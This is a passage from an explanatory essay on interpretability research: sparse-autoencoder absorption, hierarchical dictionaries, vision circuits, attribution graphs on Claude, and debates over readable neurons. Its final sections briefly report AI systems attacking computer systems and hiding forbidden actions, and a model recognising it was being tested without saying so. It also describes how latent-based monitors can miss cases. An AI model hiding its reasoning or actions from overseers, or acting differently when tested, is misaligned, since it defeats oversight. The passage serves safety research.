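The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen and Llama models. The rate varied widely between letters and was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. The rate probably understates how common absorption is, because it excludes words that several latents absorb together and words on which the main latent still fires weakly.

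In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse autoencoders, to measure an absorption rate of 0.49 for a dictionary of 65,536 latents with an average of 40 active per token. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) explain in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* that SAEBench measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes, instead of switching latents off, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those of Chanin and colleagues.

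Spelling may also be an extreme case, since a common word often has its own latent and always starts with the same letter. But absorption affects meanings too. Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, they found one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

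### No dictionary size is the right one

A small dictionary has fewer specific latents to absorb the general ones, but it also leaves out more information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested what a larger dictionary adds by inserting its latents into a smaller one. The reconstruction should improve if a latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacks, and get worse if the smaller dictionary already covers that information, because it is then counted twice.

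One study compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had directions with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller one, and most of these improved the reconstruction. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar latent. Most of the larger dictionary's remaining latents were more specific versions or combinations of latents in the smaller one.

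A dictionary can learn combinations of concepts even when neither concept contains the other. With three colours and three shapes, for example, six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square", while nine latents can do it with only one active, such as "blue square". A dictionary with room for all nine will therefore tend to learn the combinations, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

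To split such latents into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. In the penguin example, it could rewrite the merged direction b + p as "bird" plus whatever distinguishes penguins from other birds. They applied it to 49,152 GPT-2 latents, describing each with about four meta-latents from a shared set of 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

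The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. This suggests that small dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones contain latents that can be broken down further, so neither gives a definitive list of features. The meta-latents don't either, because they explained only 55% of the variance in the original latents' directions, and the researchers chose how many there would be, just as they chose the size of the first dictionary. Leask and colleagues don't rule out that a definitive list exists, but they advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

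### Right angles between categories

The example assumed that p is at right angles to b, and there is some evidence that language models arrange categories this way. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) estimated Gemma's directions for 957 nested concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning. They found that the step from a category to a narrower one was at right angles to the broader category's direction, given a suitable way of measuring angles. If "animal" is a and "bird" is a + b, then "penguin" is a + b + p, with a, b and p all at right angles to each other. The members of a simple category formed the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four.

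Two web forum posts dispute how much this means. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* extends the objection to the shapes. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, so finding a triangle is little evidence about meaning.

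Right angles can also come from the way directions are estimated. For example, suppose four unrelated words (teapot, Tuesday, gravel and sonnet) have the representations (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). If all four are treated as a category and the first two as a subcategory, their averages are (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and (½, ½, 0, 0). Subtracting the first average from the second gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is at right angles to the first, even though the categories are nonsense. Park and colleagues' estimates are more refined than plain averages, so this example shows how the pattern could arise without proving that it did. A stricter test, which a nonsense category could not pass, is whether a direction estimated from some birds also picks out other birds.

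*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out another limit of Park and colleagues' method, which works only for single-token concepts and so excludes most names. The newer study instead fits a linear map from a narrow concept's representation in an earlier layer to the broader concept's representation in a later one, for example from "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player".

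*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes this arrangement to which words occur together in text. If that is right, models trained on similar text should learn similar hierarchies, and they would therefore share the nesting that causes trouble for dictionaries.

### Keeping the bird latent active

Several newer designs try to prevent absorption by making the hole costly. The *Matryoshka* autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues, which they named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in order and divides them into nested groups. The first group has to reconstruct the input alone, then the first and second together, and so on. With x̂_m for the reconstruction from the first m latents, training minimises

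$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat x_m\|^2 .$$

Suppose the bird latent is in the first group and the penguin latent is in the second. If the bird latent fires on a penguin, the first reconstruction lacks only p, and the squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the first reconstruction lacks b + p, and the squared error is 2. The hole adds an average of 0.10 per photograph to the error and saves 0.10λ on the penalty from the first section, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than 1. If both latents are in the same group, the hole doesn't add this error.

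In Gemma-2 2B, a Matryoshka dictionary of 65,536 latents had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary of the same size. It needed an average of one latent per letter, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. However, it explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. On most tests, larger Matryoshka dictionaries performed as well as smaller ones or better, while other designs often got worse as they grew.

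Matryoshka dictionaries have fewer holes, but Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that their latents are still often redundant and still vary between training runs. They retrained such a dictionary seven times, each time keeping the encoder directions of the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds.

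A second approach builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes an autoencoder in which every top-level latent has its own small dictionary of *sublatents*, which can be active only when the top-level latent is. This follows Park and colleagues' geometry, in which "penguin" is "bird" plus a part that distinguishes penguins from other birds. If the bird latent were inactive on penguins, its penguin sublatent would have to be inactive too.

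This design, with 16 or 64 sublatents for each top-level latent, reconstructed Gemma-2 2B's activations better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder, with little extra computation. One top-level latent responded to marriage, including the Hindi and Serbian words for it, and had sublatents for divorce and engagement.

Absorption can still occur in this design, because a second top-level latent could represent penguins as b + p while the bird latent stays inactive. Muchane and colleagues add a penalty for overlap between one top-level latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. This penalty doesn't prevent absorption in the penguin example, because the overlaps between the merged latents, (b − p) · (b + p) and p · b, are both 0.

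*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) introduces a design that allows more than two levels. Each latent below the top level has one parent and can fire only if the parent does. As in the Matryoshka design, the upper levels also have to reconstruct the input on their own. During training, the method regularly takes latents that never fire and assigns them to parents that need more children.

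Cao and colleagues also showed that firing together is weak evidence of a hierarchy. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for words like "today" and "morning" fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. The usual test checks only that the parent is active whenever the child is, so it would classify political parties as a kind of time. They therefore also trained a probe to find the direction that best identifies the child's cases, and required both latents' decoder directions to align with it. If the probe finds b + p for penguins, the directions b and p each have a cosine of 0.71 with it. The direction for time words had a much lower cosine with the one for political parties.

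They compared four designs on GPT-2:

| Design | Absorption and splitting | Reconstruction | Valid parent-child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Low | Second best | Most |
| Matryoshka | Low | Worse than Tree | Fewer |
| TopK | Higher | Worse than Tree | Fewer |
| Matching pursuit | Highest | Best | Fewer |

Matching pursuit, the subject of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones did not. Its position in the table is a reason not to judge a dictionary by its reconstruction alone. The tree also has drawbacks, since more of its latents never fire and some of its parent-child pairs still fail the second condition.

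### Does the hierarchy belong to the model?

All these designs produce hierarchies, but the researcher decides much of their form in advance. Training a Matryoshka dictionary favors broad latents in the first group whether or not the model uses those concepts, and the researcher chooses the size of each group. Muchane and colleagues' design gives every top-level latent the same number of sublatents and lets only one of them fire at a time, so it can't mark a photograph as both "penguin" and "chick" under "bird". A tree gives each latent only one parent, so it can't place "penguin" under both "bird" and "swimming animal".

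Bussmann and colleagues tested their method on artificial activations built from a known tree of features. The Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the features closely, while an ordinary one absorbed parent features into their children. This shows that the method can recover a hierarchy that exists, but not what it would do with features that aren't nested. A useful control would be to apply the method to a network with random weights, since autoencoders trained on such networks can also produce latents with plausible explanations.

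*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. One latent's set can lie inside another's, which gives a hierarchy of latents. This hierarchy reflects how the model arranges its inputs and doesn't have to match human categories.

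They also prove that splitting can't always separate a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one, however many latents the dictionary has. Suppose a model arranges birds along a line by size, with kiwis at one end, ostriches at the other and flying birds in between. A ReLU latent can fire on everything above some size or everything below it. Two latents can together pick out the flying birds, which activate both. But requiring several latents to fire together can't pick out exactly the flightless birds, because any latents that all fire at both ends also fire in the middle.

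Editing the model's representations would give better evidence that it uses a hierarchy. If the model represents penguins as a kind of bird, then editing what it represents about birds in general, such as whether they lay eggs, should also change its answers about penguins, but not about seals. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* also treats this as a stronger test than showing that a method can recover or steer the link from a concept to its parent. Low absorption and better reconstruction don't replace this test, because a dictionary could achieve both with a hierarchy the model never uses.

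### What a missed case costs

Holes in a latent's coverage matter most when someone uses it as a detector. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour as things a user would want a latent to track without exceptions. Suppose a company monitors a chatbot with a latent labelled "poison", which fires on 90% of messages about poisons. If it missed a random 10%, the chance of missing five such messages in a row would be 1 in 100,000. But if the missing 10% are all the messages about arsenic, because "arsenic" has its own latent, then the "poison" latent will miss every message from someone who asks only about arsenic.

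Researchers usually check a label by looking at the inputs that activate the latent most strongly. This won't reveal the problem, because it shows whether the latent fires on the wrong inputs but not whether it fails to fire on the right ones. In the first-letter task, when autoencoders had few active latents per token, their latents tended to miss many cases, though they were rarely wrong when they fired. Such latents would be unreliable for removing a concept. For example, switching off the bird latent would remove b from robins but leave it in penguins.

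One partial remedy is to use the latent's decoder direction instead of its activation. In the penguin example, that direction is still b, and its dot product with the network's activations is 1 for every bird, including penguins. In a real network, other features overlap with b, so this readout would sometimes respond to things that aren't birds.

Finding the holes takes labelled examples, and anyone who has those can train a linear probe instead. Martin-Linares and Ling report that, in SAEBench, probes and other simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations often matched or outperformed autoencoder latents when labels were available. For detection, latents are therefore most useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to label.

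## Features built from other features: following a car detector through the layers

A single layer's dictionary can contain both "bird" and "penguin". Features also nest across layers, because each layer computes its features from those of the layer before. Olah and colleagues traced this process in InceptionV1, the image network with the unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They called a group of features and the weights that connect them a *circuit*, and one of the circuits they described detects cars.

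### From lines to a car

An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of units that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects a simpler curve detector to a later one. If both prefer the same angle, the positive weights form a curve, so the later detector fires when short pieces of curve appear all along that path. Simpler detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights in the same places.

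Olah and colleagues tested this account by setting the weights of curve detectors by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred from the trained network. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. Later layers use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

In a later layer, one unit detects cars by looking for windows in the upper part of its patch of the picture and wheels in the lower part. An invented version with simple weights shows why position matters:

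$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{window}_{\text{top}} + \text{wheel}_{\text{bottom}} - \text{window}_{\text{bottom}} - \text{wheel}_{\text{top}} - 1).$$

If each part counts as 1 when present, an upright car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. A shop window above an empty pavement gives 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who knew that wheel and window units feed this unit, but not at which positions, could not predict these differences.

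### Car signals in dog detectors

In the next layer, where Olah and colleagues expected another car unit, they found that the car unit fed into several units that mainly detected dogs. They took this as a case of superposition, since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

When car and dog features share units, a later layer has to separate them again. Suppose unit u₁ fires for dogs facing left and for cars, and unit u₂ fires for dogs facing right and for cars. A single dog activates one of them, and a car activates both. A later unit that computes ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1) gives 0 for the dog and 1 for the car. It fails only when an image contains two dogs facing opposite ways, which also gives 1.

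Nick Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, has since withdrawn this interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads out the combination the way the last unit in the example does. Cammarata now attributes the car signals to ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no second published circuit with the right structure for superposition. Under either interpretation, the label "dog" leaves out part of what these units respond to.

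### Counting the paths

A full description of a unit has to cover both what activates it, which depends on the layers below, and what effect it has, which depends on the layers above. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron helps the model produce "John" for two inputs that have little in common, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automatically written description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

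Even if every unit had a good label, explaining how one unit affects another several layers later would mean following every path between them. Suppose a curve unit affects a car unit through two layers of two units each. The first layer detects circles and arches, and the second detects wheels and eyes. When all the units are active, the effect along each path is the product of its weights (invented here):

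| Path | Weights | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| curve → circle → wheel → car | 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 |
| curve → arch → wheel → car | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| curve → circle → eye → car | 2 × 1 × (−1) | −2 |
| curve → arch → eye → car | 1 × 1 × (−1) | −1 |

The total effect is 2, half that of the strongest path alone. In a photograph where other inputs keep the eye unit inactive, the two paths through it contribute nothing and the total rises to 5. The effect of curves on the car detector therefore depends on the photograph.

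Two units with k layers of n units between them are connected by nᵏ paths. Two layers of two units give 4 paths, and ten layers of 100 units give 10²⁰. Most of these paths have little effect, but a researcher doesn't know in advance which ones matter. Units with several meanings make the problem worse. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections. A path through four such units has 625 possible combinations of meanings.

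Errors in the labels also accumulate. If each step in an explanation is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a ten-step explanation is right only about 60% of the time. Mistakes in early layers matter most because so many later features depend on those layers. For example, if a dictionary's "wheel" latent doesn't activate on bicycle wheels, every explanation that relies on it has the same gap.

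### Tracing one prompt through Claude

Since the important paths vary with the input, researchers at Anthropic trace them for one prompt at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps leading to a language model's next word. They build it from a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so its latents can replace the layer's neurons. In their version, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, which shortens many of the paths.

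They construct the graph as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt, and record which latents are active for each token.
2. Hold the model's attention patterns (which determine where each token takes information from) and its normalisation factors fixed at their values for this prompt.
3. Add an *error node* wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, so that the total is exactly right.
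4. Calculate how much each active latent adds to each later one.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little effect on the output, and group latents with similar meanings by hand.

With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the contributions to a latent simply add up. If a_s is the activation of an earlier node s, and w_{s→t} is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t, the total input to latent t is

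$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to activate a group that made the model output "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

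As an invented example of how the formula divides credit, suppose the "say Austin" latent receives 2.4 from Texas, 1.0 from the latents for capitals, 0.6 directly from Dallas and 0.5 from an error node. The total is 4.5, of which the direct route from Dallas provides 13% and the error node 11%. The graph doesn't show where the error node's share came from, because error nodes have no inputs.

The graph describes the transcoder's substitute for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents, hardly affected the latents that promote saying a capital, and made Claude name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas latents with California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made Claude answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude uses an intermediate step for the state, though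 the graph simplifies how.

The method can also find steps that are hard to guess from the output. Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there changed the last word, but suppressing them at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like these in about half of the poems they studied.

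### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues judged that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure doesn't measure how much of the computation they explained. Even for the successful prompts, they say, what they found covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One obstacle is the size of the graph. About a hundred latents are active at each token, and the graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph still explains about 80% of the behaviour, but it has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

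The error nodes contain what the transcoder failed to capture, which Ameisen and colleagues call "dark matter". When Claude refused a malware request written in jumbled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes for the jumbled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how Claude had recognised the request as harmful.

Holding attention fixed hides another part of the computation. When Claude correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens following "(b)", but it didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the right option. The graphs also normally omit inactive latents. Claude has latents for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why Claude invented an answer, a researcher may need to know what suppressed those latents.

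Splitting and absorption are problems here too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no single latent that was active in all of them. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. Grouping latents by hand in the final diagrams partly fixes this, but the researchers have to decide which latents belong together.

Errors accumulate when latents replace parts of a model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers in an 18-layer language model with their largest transcoder, without correcting its errors. The most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. They also made the same small change in the original model and in an error-corrected substitute, then compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity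 of about 0.8 one layer later, and the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore more trustworthy for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed transcoders and sparse autoencoders because they had concluded that single neurons were too tangled to interpret. Cammarata argues that this conclusion was mostly wrong, and that researchers should study a network's own neurons instead of training a second network to replace them.

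In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one might have separate neurons for specific kinds.

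In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate neurons. Cammarata attributes many apparently unrelated responses to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron gradually extends what it already does. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The estimate depends on whether such a history counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against taking the exact number too seriously.

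The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though text on a closely related topic would be harder to rule out. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

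Shone and Dunlap's results are consistent with this. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron that responds to many different things may therefore still be interpretable in any one context. Each fact was usually spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

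Older evidence favours dictionary directions over individual neurons. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed 560 people sets of pictures. Each set strongly activated either a neuron in the image network ResNet50 or a direction that a dictionary method had extracted from pictures activating that neuron. People recognised what the pictures had in common more easily for the dictionary directions, especially in the deepest layers. These results don't rule out readable neurons in newer designs, but they are a reason to test Cammarata's claim on many networks, with raters who have no stake in the answer.

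The number of neurons that matter is a separate problem. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. The results for four families without experts were:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
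| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rose because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell. This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, but even with an accurate label for every neuron, a researcher would still have to make sense of hundreds of thousands of active neurons for a single token, and far more paths between them.

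Clean neurons can also differ between networks. A neuron that first responds to "iy" could extend to "diy" in one training run and to common misspellings like "skiying" or "taxiying" in another. Both neurons would be readable, but a label for one would be wrong for the other. This would help explain how most neurons in a language model could be readable even though only a small minority of GPT-2 neurons recurred across training runs.

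### From full explanation to monitoring

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier.

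The behavior of newer models is another reason for the change. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also cites cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what such a model was representing when it acted, and even a partial answer is often useful.

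A newer tool gives that kind of answer without tracing paths. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that someone was testing it but didn't say so. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but these aren't necessarily true, so the researchers checked the audit's findings with other methods.

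Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a simpler tool, the *J++ lens*, in *Circuits Updates*. It applies one linear map per layer to read out concepts the model is using partway through its reasoning. Such tools could reveal "Texas" in the Dallas example, but they wouldn't show which earlier features produced it or what later layers did with it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that, if solved, would directly help make advanced AI safe.

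These decisions don't refute the Goodfire essay. Cammarata's evidence is about whether a model's parts have short descriptions, while the Anthropic team is choosing which methods to rely on in the near future. Readable parts would make full explanation more feasible, but researchers would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them interact. Cammarata proposes having AI agents run the necessary experiments on a large scale. Tigges and colleagues' study shows that agents can describe single neurons, which is a much smaller task than explaining a whole computation.

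### Do circuits recur as well?

Separately trained networks may share features but not circuits, so researchers can't assume that an explanation of how one network reaches an answer applies to another. For example, two networks could both have units for wheels, windows, roads and cars, with one detecting cars from wheels and windows and the other from windows and roads. The matching units would respond alike on ordinary street photographs, so comparing their activations on those photographs wouldn't reveal the difference. A photograph of a car in a showroom might reveal it, because there is no road in the picture.

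Olah and colleagues wrote that a proper test would require finding corresponding features in several layers of different models, then showing that similar weights connect them. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, along with detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, but did not claim to have systematically compared the circuits behind these features.

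The averaging experiments on image networks come closer to testing whether the connections match. Ainsworth and colleagues matched the units of two wide ResNets and then averaged their weights, and the resulting network worked about as well as the originals. If the matched units had been connected in unrelated ways, averaging should usually have hurt performance. But the averaged network can work well even if some connections differ, so this is only indirect evidence for shared circuits.

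In the small arithmetic networks, general methods recurred more reliably than exact circuits. Olah and colleagues suggest that something similar may be true of image networks, whose circuits contain repeated patterns they call *motifs*. For example, InceptionV1 detects dog heads facing left and right in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in units that respond to heads facing either way. Another network might use this motif for cats or cars. A researcher who knew the motif would know what kind of circuit to look for, but would still have to find the units that form it.

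In large language models, the swap of France for Germany showed that one model's later layers can use another model's description of a country. This is evidence that the models share an interface between the earlier layers, which identify the country, and the later layers, which look up its capital. The models could still carry out either step in different ways.

Attribution graphs could offer a stricter test if they are detailed enough. Any model that works out the answer in two steps must get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, so finding those steps in two models would be weak evidence that their circuits match. A better test would be to use one model's graph to predict something about the other model that the task doesn't require, such as how strongly the direct route from Dallas to Austin contributes, or which wrong answer the model gives when researchers suppress a particular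 group of latents. If such predictions held, researchers could use one model's graph to decide which connections to check first in another.
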